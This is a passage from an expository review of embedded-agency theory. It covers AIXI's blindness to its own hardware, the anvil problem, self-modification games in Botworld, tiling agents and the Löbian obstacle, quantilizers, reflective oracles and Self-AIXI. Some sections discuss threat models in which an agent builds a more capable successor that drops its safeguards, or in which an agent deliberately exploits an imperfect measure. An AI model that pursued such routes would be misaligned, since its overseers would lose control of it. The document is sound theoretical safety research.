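Bensinger had also written that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its experience ends. This is wrong under the standard definition. Some programs in the mixture run forever without printing another percept, as Wyeth later pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's post. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1.

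In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in that cycle. If the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3% probability to never receiving another percept. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to a 3% chance of entering a state with a reward of 0 and never leaving it, so the agent can account for death in its plans without an explicit concept of it.

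Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can get 0.3 per step by staying alive. Death is worth 0, so the agent avoids certain death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.7 per step while death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the behaviour of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent designed to prefer death might destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further.

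Their other results give Bensinger's worry some support. AIXI learns only from histories in which it has survived, so each step it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Suppose it begins by giving equal weight to a safe environment and to one that is identical except for a 10% chance of death per step. After ten steps, the risky environment's weight relative to the safe one is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so AIXI considers the safe one almost three times as likely. This happens even if the risky environment is the real one. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero.

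AIXI can still believe that a different action would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe a world in which one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An AIXI that expects the jump to be fatal never jumps, so it never sees evidence against its belief. Whether AIXI drops the anvil therefore depends on how much prior weight it gives to the hypothesis that doing so is fatal. Its prior includes that hypothesis, but nothing guarantees that the weight is large enough to stop it from dropping the anvil.

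Bensinger added in the comments that a program that halts describes everything coming to an end, whereas a person can picture the world continuing without them. An anonymous AIXI specialist who read a draft thought such distinctions were somewhat arbitrary, because receiving no more observations is no different in practice from seeing black forever with a fixed reward. The specialist seems to be right about an agent that cares only about its reward, but Bensinger's distinction would matter for an agent with goals about what happens after it is gone.

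### Whether AIXI's environments can contain its own machinery

In an earlier LessWrong exchange, participants discussed what the simplest description of the world would look like to an AIXI with a body. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that turn its actions into percepts, rather than universes. One commenter reasoned that the shortest such program would be a simulation of physics plus some extra code. The code would override the physics at the machine's output port to insert whatever action AIXI chose, and would copy the signals at its input port. If AIXI then considered smashing its processor without damaging either port, this program would predict that AIXI's actions would keep arriving at the output port as before.

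Another commenter replied that an AIXI that had studied its own hardware, or similar computers, would find that ordinary physics explains its actions more simply than physics with an exception at one port. The first commenter answered that if AIXI's actions are computed inside a simulated world, the action AIXI is considering makes no difference there. All actions have the same value in that world, so that world can't affect AIXI's choice.

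A numerical example shows how strong this answer is. Suppose AIXI gives 99% of the weight to the simulation without the override, which predicts a total reward of 40 whatever AIXI chooses. The simulation with the override has the other 1%, and predicts 41 if AIXI smashes the processor and 40 if it doesn't. AIXI will smash the processor, because its choice affects the predicted reward only in the simulation with the override, even though it gives 99% of the weight to the correct account of its own hardware.

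A commenter called V_V found a hypothesis that partly avoids this problem. The hypothesis is a program that lets AIXI's next action take effect, then ignores all its later ones and hands control to a subroutine that represents the physical machine. The next action matters because it could damage or improve the subroutine. So AIXI can represent a change to what will act in its place, even though the formula doesn't treat the subroutine as AIXI.

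Two difficulties remain. The first is that the subroutine, like the clones Hutter imagined, can only approximate AIXI. The second is that AIXI would need to find a program like V_V's convincing before a modification, but such a program is long and makes distinctive predictions only about what happens afterward.

Another commenter, Cyan, argued at length that AIXI could learn anything a person could. Bensinger replied by distinguishing hypotheses about what the world is like from hypotheses about where the agent is in it. In Bensinger's view, AIXI can simulate a human scientist who understands AIXI's hardware perfectly, but it cannot represent the idea that it is that hardware. Cyan eventually found the barrier in AIXI's formula, where a simulated AIXI's inputs never determine its outputs because the real AIXI supplies those outputs. Cyan had doubts again after rereading one of Hutter's papers.

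Rob's remedy in *The Problem with AIXI* is to let the agent learn how its experiences are connected to the physical world. AIXI has a fixed rule that its percepts are whatever the environment program prints. Rob would replace this rule with a range of "bridge hypotheses", such as that seeing a 4 is a certain pattern of bits in a certain machine. The agent would favour simple physical laws combined with simple bridges. Xia objects that nobody has done the mathematics or shown that this would work better, and Rob accepts that as a reasonable worry.

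### Learning about the body by watching it

According to Wyeth, who discussed it with him, Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch itself act. It would learn to predict what it saw its body do, and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

The commenter dankane took this idea further by supposing that AIXI discovers a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could make a trivial change to BRAIN at an unimportant moment and observe that its body then did something it hadn't chosen. Bensinger agreed that AIXI could learn all this, but thought it would treat BRAIN like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, with less care than people take when experimenting on themselves. Dankane replied that AIXI would still expect to be unable to affect anything if BRAIN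 were destroyed, which seemed reason enough to be careful.

In the anvil case, dankane's reply is convincing. AIXI can protect a computer without identifying with it, just as a diver looks after an air tank. But the reply assumes that AIXI has already learned what BRAIN does, and AIXI has to learn this from changes small enough to survive.

Another commenter suggested running one AIXI on several machines in different cities that share their data. When one machine broke, the agent would no longer be able to see or act in that city, and so could learn what losing every machine would mean. A third idea was to put several copies of AIXItl in a room with mirrors and let them read one another's percepts. If an anvil landed on one copy, the others would read garbage from it. One objection is that destroying one copy doesn't interrupt another's percepts, so the survivor just receives new data. It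 would have to infer that the same thing could happen to it, and Rob says AIXI can't do that because it doesn't regard itself as one mind among many.

Wyeth has since worked out a version of Hutter's argument in detail. The two had disagreed for some time before they found that they were assuming different rules for what AIXI does after a history containing actions it wouldn't have chosen. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near AIXI's processor, and its formula selects "raise the left arm" but the right arm goes up. Under the obvious rule, the history records the action "raise the right arm". AIXI then carries on as if someone less skilful had briefly chosen its actions, and learns nothing about the magnet's effect on them.

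Under Wyeth's alternative, AIXI ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what it would have chosen in each past cycle from its percepts alone. In the reconstructed history, it chose the left arm and saw the right one move. It can learn that magnets near a certain box make its body move differently from how it chose, and eventually that physical damage to the box corrupts its actions in general. It then has good reason to expect that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. Wyeth proved that if something interferes with such an agent's actions in a computable way, the agent gets the same expected reward as an undisturbed AIXI in a world that includes the interference.

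Fox notes in *Anvil Problem* that a redefinition like this may solve the problem in practice. The redefinition works better for damage than for upgrades. An approximation of AIXI that gained computing power might count its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption, but Wyeth couldn't prove that it would.

### Training the missing caution

Xia's main proposal in *The Problem with AIXI* is to teach AIXI to be careful without changing its beliefs. Its trainers could lower its reward slightly when it lifts the anvil and raise its reward when it backs away from a volcano. They could hold a magnet to one of its fuses and let it watch its right arm slow down. They could also reward anything that looked like a hardware upgrade. If AIXI expected no reward from an event, it would avoid that event, whether or not it knew the event would kill it.

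Rob replies that this teaches AIXI what its trainers consider dangerous, so it won't learn to avoid a threat that they would miss. A small punishment near the edge of a cliff also doesn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And AIXI may learn that its trainers' hands move toward a button just before each punishment, and consider what would happen without the hands. Xia suggests increasing the punishments step by step until AIXI expects a very large one. Rob replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI does.

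Some jobs make the training harder. If AIXI is working on a cure for cancer, its trainers can punish it for going near a cliff. But if its job is to rescue mountain climbers, it has to work on cliffs, where one wrong movement could destroy it.

Several readers thought any learner would face these problems. Cyan remarked that small children would regularly die from this kind of mistake if their parents didn't watch them. Another commenter noted that people who can't feel pain go blind or lose limbs through injuries that others would avoid, so human caution depends partly on a built-in punishment signal. V_V observed that no agent can be sure of doing well in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The specialist who read Bensinger's draft thought that raising an AIXI might be easier than raising a teenager, because AIXI explores no more than is rational.

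Bensinger answered that ignorance and bias can each cause the same accident. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, while a dualist might do so even after seeing a thousand accidents, because its starting assumptions keep it from applying their lessons to itself. He accepted that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI began without a concept of death but reliably acquired one. Wyeth's version suggests that a modified AIXI could learn at least the practical part of that concept if people carefully tampered with it before exposing it to such dangers.

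Training an agent to upgrade itself is less promising. Rob points out that an AIXI rewarded for upgrades learns which changes make people press the reward button, not which changes would improve its decisions. It could still learn to value some benefits that show up in its percepts. For example, if a new processor halved the time per cycle, the world would seem to move at half speed. But AIXI can't value an upgrade for improving its later choices, because it calculates expected reward as if those choices will be perfect anyway.

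### A game that only a rewritten robot can win

Soares accepted that AIXI may never need to become more intelligent, but argued that an agent can have other reasons to rewrite itself. To show this, he used Botworld, a simulated world made of a grid of cells. Its robots carry their programs in registers, small units of memory that are part of the world and that other robots can inspect.

His first example, in a comment, was a three-step game. The player's robot starts in the left cell, and another robot holding something valuable stands in the right cell. The player wants the other robot to move left, which it will do only if a visitor has stayed for two turns and the visitor's code is exactly the smallest program that never does anything. The player's robot wins by moving right and replacing its own program with that one. An AIXI could move right and then output "pass" forever, which looks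 the same from outside, but its registers would still contain AIXI, so the other robot would not move.

The Precommitment game is a more elaborate version. A robot called Rob (not the Rob in the dialogue) starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. A robot called Omega is in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that Rob can't break. After five steps, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are holding.

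Omega will trade by dropping its cargo on the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop his on the same step. It can't simulate something as large as AIXItl to find out, so it reads the first eight of Rob's registers. These must contain a short program that visibly does nothing except wait one turn and drop the cargo, after which it may run any other code. To win, Rob moves right on the first step, shows Omega the required program, makes the trade on the third step, picks up the $100 on the fourth and returns home on the fifth.

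Soares wrote a small robot that does this, but it follows a fixed list of instructions and would be useless at anything else. He wanted to know whether a general learner could discover this strategy. He let the game repeat indefinitely, with Rob's memory carrying over between rounds, and imagined an AIXItl running in Rob's registers. One register would supply its percepts and another would receive its actions.

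This AIXItl cannot win the $100, no matter how large it is or how long it trains. It chooses only what goes into the output register, but Omega reads the registers that hold its program. Soares concluded that AIXItl, once it is part of the world, isn't superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and length. Hutter's theorem compares programs by the actions they output, but Omega also responds to how the program is written.

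One reader objected that people would fail this test too, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of instructions by force of will. Soares replied that an ideal agent should still be able to win. But AIXItl could learn from its percepts exactly what Omega wants and still lose because it is unable to do it, so losing doesn't show that it misunderstood anything.

The game does show that a physical agent can affect the world by routes other than its official channel. Omega reads registers whose contents Rob never sent as a message, and in Soares's companion game, Heating Up, another player responds to the warmth of Rob's processor. Restricting an agent's output register doesn't limit what others can learn by examining the machine.

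### Rewiring the robot

Soares had considered the obvious fix, letting AIXItl's output change its own registers, and objected that the result would stop being AIXItl after the first step. The theorems about AIXItl assume that it will keep choosing the actions, so they wouldn't apply to whatever it turned into. Another commenter expected such an agent to do badly, because it would start without knowing how to program itself and would almost certainly install something useless before it learned better. Everitt's later theorem about ignorant agents, which see no loss in installing a useless program, supports this.

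A defender of AIXItl answered that every physical version needs a component to turn its output into movement, and the pure definition doesn't specify what that component should do. If the designers build one that can't move the robot to the right, no program can move it right, however intelligent. On this view, Soares had attributed to AIXItl a failure caused by a badly chosen component.

Both sides have a point. A connection that reaches the registers would let AIXItl attempt the winning move, and AIXItl would still make the first choice. But the same connection would also let it delete itself, a possibility it leaves out of its calculations.

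One commenter proposed a way to connect AIXItl to the robot that avoids the danger. AIXItl runs as a virtual program, and its output in each cycle is a complete new program for the robot. Before running the new program, the robot saves a backup of AIXItl. The designers use a programming language in which every program eventually stops, give the new program no access to the backup, and add a final instruction to reload the backup, so that AIXItl regains control of the robot each cycle.

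This could satisfy Omega, who inspects only eight registers. It also keeps the decision rule intact, because the temporary program is just another helper from AIXItl's side of the channel. The commenter admitted that the arrangement leaves AIXItl with no understanding of death and no control over the backup, and that a stricter Omega might demand an empty backup register. Letting the temporary programs choose where to keep the backup would help with that demand. No version of the scheme lets AIXItl replace itself permanently, so it would fail against an opponent who insisted on that.

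### Building a better machine outside

Bensinger and Soares give good evidence that AIXI can't represent a change to itself as a change to itself. It doesn't follow that AIXI can't bring about a more capable machine, and both of them said things that count against that conclusion.

Soares considered the objection that an AIXItl outside Botworld, if given the job of designing Rob's program, could write one that wins the $100. He agreed that it could, although the same algorithm can never win when it runs inside the robot.

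Bensinger made a similar concession in the dialogue. If an immortal AIXI were building computable AIs to work in its environment, he wrote, it would soon learn not to build dualistic ones. Suppose it builds two robots to pick apples. The dualistic one takes itself apart for spare parts in the first week, while the other maintains itself and keeps picking. AIXI sees which design brings more apples and builds more of that kind, without having to apply the lesson to itself.

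This weakens another of Bensinger's conclusions. He argued that even the best dualistic agents wouldn't undergo an intelligence explosion and so weren't plausible candidates for a dangerous AI. That may be true if an agent can improve only by editing its own program. But as Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011, it might be enough for a system to program another AI. A computable dualist that is good at engineering could build a successor with a realistic view of itself, and that successor could make the later improvements.

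The first agent could still make a mistake in creating its successor. Suppose the best design for the successor used the first agent's own processors as parts. Unless the agent had learned what those processors did, it would approve the plan, expecting to be there afterwards to give the successor orders.

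## 2013 to 2025: agents that model themselves and trust their successors

An agent that builds a better reasoner than itself can't predict everything the new one will do. If it could, it would already know the better decisions and wouldn't need the help. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Vingean reflection* uses this term, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one can't predict.

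The theorems about realistic agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows what every replacement program would do. Without that knowledge, the agent needs a general argument that covers all of its successor's actions, such as "it will check that each action is safe before taking it". People rely on similar arguments about themselves. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but not each movement, and trusts his later self with the details.

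### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles. A theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to the most direct way of building one.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a simple design to show the difficulty. For every observation, the agent has a fallback action, which might be to do nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action together with a proof that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it isn't.

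Anyone who believes the agent's axioms can see that this design never does worse than its fallback. The suggester might then propose building a successor with the same design and axioms, *T*. The agent could try to repeat the argument that convinced its designers: the successor will take either its fallback action or an action that *T* proves to be at least as good, and if *T* proves this, it is true, so the successor never does worse than its fallback.

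The step from "*T* proves it" to "it is true" causes the trouble. Let φ be the statement that a certain action is at least as good as the fallback, and let □φ mean that *T* proves φ. The agent has to prove, within *T*, that

$$\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like *T* can prove that □φ implies φ only if it can already prove φ. A short argument for his theorem uses Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that □φ implies φ, and add the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that *T* doesn't prove φ. It can also prove that if *T* doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" to *T* can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means "φ is false" contradicts *T*, so *T* proves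 φ.

An agent that could justify trusting its successor in this way could therefore prove φ for every action the successor might take. It could prove that the fallback is the worst possible choice, and it would approve anything. If it uses the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, it can't prove the trust statement, so it can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

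The Gödel machine is closely related to this design, and is essentially the same if the fallback is to continue with the same kind of proof search. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this fallback makes it very hard for the suggester to prove that any change is worthwhile.

### Why too much trust is also dangerous

Giving the agent the missing trust as an extra axiom can make it put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

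They call this the procrastination paradox. It requires only that an agent trust its later self enough, so replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically avoid it. One system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities has almost the same flaw. An agent that uses only the axioms of set theory escapes the paradox because it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button by default. The obstacle that prevents it from approving good successors also prevents it from accepting the bad argument for waiting.

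Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest way round the obstacle is to let each generation use slightly weaker axioms. *T*<sub>0</sub> is set theory, *T*<sub>1</sub> is *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> is *T*<sub>1</sub> plus the same axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>. After seven rewrites, the agent uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't justify another.

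Fallenstein had also found an infinite sequence of true theories in which each trusts the next, so the rewrites need never stop. The trust covers only statements of the form "at every time, a certain checkable condition holds", such as "up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world". If such a statement is false, some finite stretch of history will disprove it. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, because no finite wait can disprove it.

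An agent under this restriction can still use expected reward if it discounts the future. Suppose utility is at most 1 per step and each step counts for half as much as the one before. The eleventh step and all later steps can then add at most about 0.002 to the total. The agent can compare two plans over finite periods and allow for the largest possible remainder, so the comparison becomes a series of checkable conditions. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that agents of this general type can tile in worlds described by a network of causes and effects with a particular structure. These results all concern agents that know enough about their world to write proofs about it. Fallenstein and Soares accept that this is unrealistic for the physical environment, but expect a self-improving AI to use formal logic when it wants high confidence about the source code of its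 next version.

### Trust without proofs

An agent that reasons with probabilities may find it easier to trust its successors, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this observation to sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't modify that version when given the chance.

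Their agents follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, rather than the one that is best given its present observation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so the updateless agent pays.

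In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, much as one could write out AIXI's whole table of actions in advance. Demski and his two co-authors prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world responds only to its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another of equal value acts the same way without one. The condition on the world's responses excludes Soares's Precommitment game, in which Omega reads the robot's registers. Demski and his co-authors find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles every choice in a single calculation, so no version of it ever has to trust another.

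In another version of the theory, the agent decides one observation at a time. This is more realistic because the agent has to do new thinking at each step, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 on average and green $2, so it presses red. It will press green only if it thinks the chance of green on the other occasion is above one third.

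Demski and colleagues therefore had to assume that the agent faces no coordination problems of this kind. They criticise their own proof because the agent trusts itself only under a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They try to weaken this assumption, for example by letting each self-modification change only one later choice. They present the work as mathematical sketches.

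### Handing work to something smarter

Even perfect tiling would solve only part of the problem, because a successor can reason well and still pursue the wrong goal. *Embedded Agency* describes an odd balance of power between an agent and the successor it designs. Each has all the power in a sense, the first agent because it decides exactly what to build and the successor because it is much more intelligent.

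The successor may also have trouble working out what its builder wants. Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may want something that makes no sense to the adult, and clever questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

If the first agent can't state its goal exactly, it must select a successor by some imperfect measure. The harder it selects for high scores, the more small errors in the measure matter. A basketball coach who picks players only by height will get taller players, but their skill won't match their height. More intense searches bring worse problems, because the best-scoring design may lie in a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal, or may score well by deliberately exploiting the measure.

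One remedy is for the agent to search less hard. A "quantilizer" takes a set of options that are safe on average, keeps the best-looking fraction of them, and picks one at random. If the average error in the original set is 0.01 and the agent picks from the top tenth, it will overestimate the value of its choice by at most 0.1 on average. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, so its successor may search as hard as it can and lose the safeguard.

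Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside the world faces the same problem just by continuing to exist. Its future self is another part of the environment, so keeping its own goals over time is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them. AIXI avoids this problem in theory because its formula assumes that the same rule will choose every later action.

### An agent that the environment computes

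Orseau and Ring had already dropped this assumption in 2012. They started with an agent that outputs both an action and the program to run at the next step. They then let the environment edit that program before running it. In the last stage, they removed the separate computer on which the agent ran. The environment itself carries out the agent's computations, and actions and percepts disappear from the formula:

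$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the agent's complete state at time *t*, including its code and memory. The function ρ gives the probability of each state given the earlier ones, *u* is the utility function, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight on step *t*. The best agent is the starting program of at most *l* bits with the highest value. The length limit applies only at the start, so the agent can grow afterwards.

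Suppose the designers can install one of two programs. The first earns a reward of 1 per step but attracts attacks that have a 20% chance of destroying it at each step. The second hides and earns 0.6 per step, with a 2% risk. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one, the first program is worth about 3.6 and the second about 5.1, so the designers should install the second. The calculation directly includes the danger to the agent's code, as well as any improvement to its hardware.

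Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a "heart", a pattern that must survive. Moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the agent needn't contain any representation of its goal.

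The definition does not require the agent to predict its own actions. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference by comparing programs from outside and selecting the best one, which may or may not reason about itself. They also note that few guarantees are possible once the environment can read an agent's code. For any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment.

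*Embedded Agency* objects that this approach relies on a superintelligent designer outside the world, whereas a real agent has to improve itself from within. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to include every difficulty of being part of the world, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. If the agent uses the formula to choose its own next version, it takes over the designer's job and has to reason about a successor. Fallenstein and Soares found the Löbian obstacle in this situation.

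### Why AIXI has no exact copy among its hypotheses

A less drastic approach keeps AIXI's formula and gives the agent better hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but isn't computable itself, so if it met another AIXI, none of its hypotheses would correctly describe its world.

Most guarantees for learners of this type assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. When it isn't, AIXI can still predict almost as well as any computable predictor, but its beliefs about what produces its observations may swing back and forth forever. Game theorists call the required property a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the way the other players really behave.

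Making the agents computable isn't enough to fix this. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and each chooses its move by simulating the other. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. Game theorists usually avoid this loop by assuming the players already know how everyone will behave. For instance, each player knows that the other plays every move a third of the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy. But an AIXI-style agent is supposed to learn from experience how others behave.

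Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, remove this gap. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about programs, but not about programs that use the oracle itself. Those questions need a stronger oracle, which has the same limit, and so on without end. A reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that consult it, such as whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 exceeds a given number, even if that machine consults the oracle about itself.

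The oracle can avoid contradictions by answering at random. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

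### Reflective AIXI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used reflective oracles to define reflective AIXI in 2015. Both the agent and the environments it considers can consult the same oracle, so a hypothesis can include another agent of the same kind. The agent can also calculate probabilities for its own actions the same way it does for its percepts.

Reflective AIXI can trust its later choices because an agent acts optimally overall if it always picks the best action given how it will behave later, and predicts that behaviour correctly. Wyeth notes that the construction uses this fact implicitly. Reflective AIXI doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so it avoids the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

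The new hypotheses also make the agent easier to compute than AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers and eventually settle on the right ones. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has a randomised algorithm that one can stop at any time for its current best guess. No one has shown that exact AIXI has such an algorithm.

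Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter call this its main limitation and say it isn't clear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Like AIXI, it would gain nothing from a faster processor. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, which excludes a successor that can think of moves its builder can't.

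### Self-AIXI and the swimmer who stays on the island

AIXI plans by considering every possible sequence of its own future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent that replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour. AlphaZero and MuZero inspired the design. These game-playing programs search for good moves, then learn to predict the moves the search will select. The learned predictions make later searches more effective, though nobody had a full theory of why this works so well.

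Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted list of environments, as AIXI does, and a second list of policies that it might itself be following. Each action it takes raises the weight of the policies that predicted it. To choose an action, it looks only one step ahead and lets the predicted policies fill in the rest:

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q_\nu^\pi(h,a)$$

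The first sum averages over policies π and the second over environments ν, both weighted by how well they fit the history *h*. *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in environment ν and then following policy π.

Suppose Self-AIXI can either take a reward of 4 or enter a corridor that leads to a second junction, where turning right gives a reward of 10 and turning left gives nothing. At first, it assigns equal probability to turning either way at the second junction, so it values the corridor at 5 and enters. At the junction, it calculates that turning right has the higher value and turns right. After several visits, it assigns a 90% probability to turning right, and its estimate of the corridor's value rises to 9. AIXI would have valued the corridor at 10 from the start, because it plans both turns together.

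Catt and colleagues prove that the expected value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches that of AIXI's if Self-AIXI is what they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's expected shortfall after any action it could take next is not much larger than after the actions it actually takes. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. In their experiments, a runnable approximation of Self-AIXI beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

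Wyeth considers the assumption obscure and thinks it essentially assumes the conclusion. He credits his counterexample, "sink or swim", to a researcher known as Diffractor. In it, an agent on an island would like to be on another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

Suppose staying has a value of 4, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 10 and jumps. If Self-AIXI starts with a 20% expectation that it would swim, it values jumping at 2 and stays. In the water it would always choose swimming over sinking, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

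Catt and colleagues also assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies, and they leave the choice of such a list to later work. Wyeth says reflective oracles solve this problem easily. Reflective oracles don't help the swimmer, because it may have the right description of itself on the list and still give that description too little weight.

### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps separate lists of hypotheses about itself and about the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", which uses a single list. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole history, so each program has to predict the actions as well as the percepts. People had often assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

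Because the programs predict its actions, joint AIXI treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two descriptions of its factory. Machines like it inspect their bolts 90% of the time in a well-run factory and 10% of the time in a badly run one. Whether or not they inspect, they get a reward of 1 in the well-run factory and nothing in the badly run one. Joint AIXI would calculate that it has a 90% chance of being in the well-run factory if it chooses to inspect, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. It would therefore inspect even if doing so reduced its reward by 0.1, while AIXI would skip the inspection because it doesn't treat its choice as evidence.

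Joint AIXI looks further ahead than Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it maximises over each later action as if it will control that action. It learns from what it has done, but it doesn't account for the chance that it will fail to carry out its plans.

The proven failure occurs in a world where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 in each cycle and receives the same digit as its reward. For at least one sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's method assigns to the next reward matching the action never settles near 1. Each program must predict the actions as well as the rewards, so a misleading sequence of actions can keep shifting weight toward programs that are wrong about the rewards. AIXI's own mixture doesn't have this problem, because one of its programs copies the action to the reward and never loses weight for failing to predict the actions.

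Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assumed it would because its actions, like AIXI's, are too hard to compute for any program on its list. They also found that rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 is a partial remedy. The agent then learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open.

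### Heat and radiation

In the Heating Up game, Soares had asked whether AIXI could recognize that its own computation has physical effects. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. It can take one safely, or crack a code to open the box and take all ten. Cracking the code requires so much computation that the agent's processor gets hot, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. Soares argued that AIXI could never represent this danger, because it doesn't model itself as running on hardware.

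Wyeth isn't convinced, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware performs can learn what usually follows from them, including heat. If it has no such control, the game is somewhat unfair to it, but it can still learn to predict that it will heat up. He suggests a harder version of the game in which the heat makes the agent's processor malfunction, so that the agent takes actions it didn't intend. AIXI wouldn't learn to predict this, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

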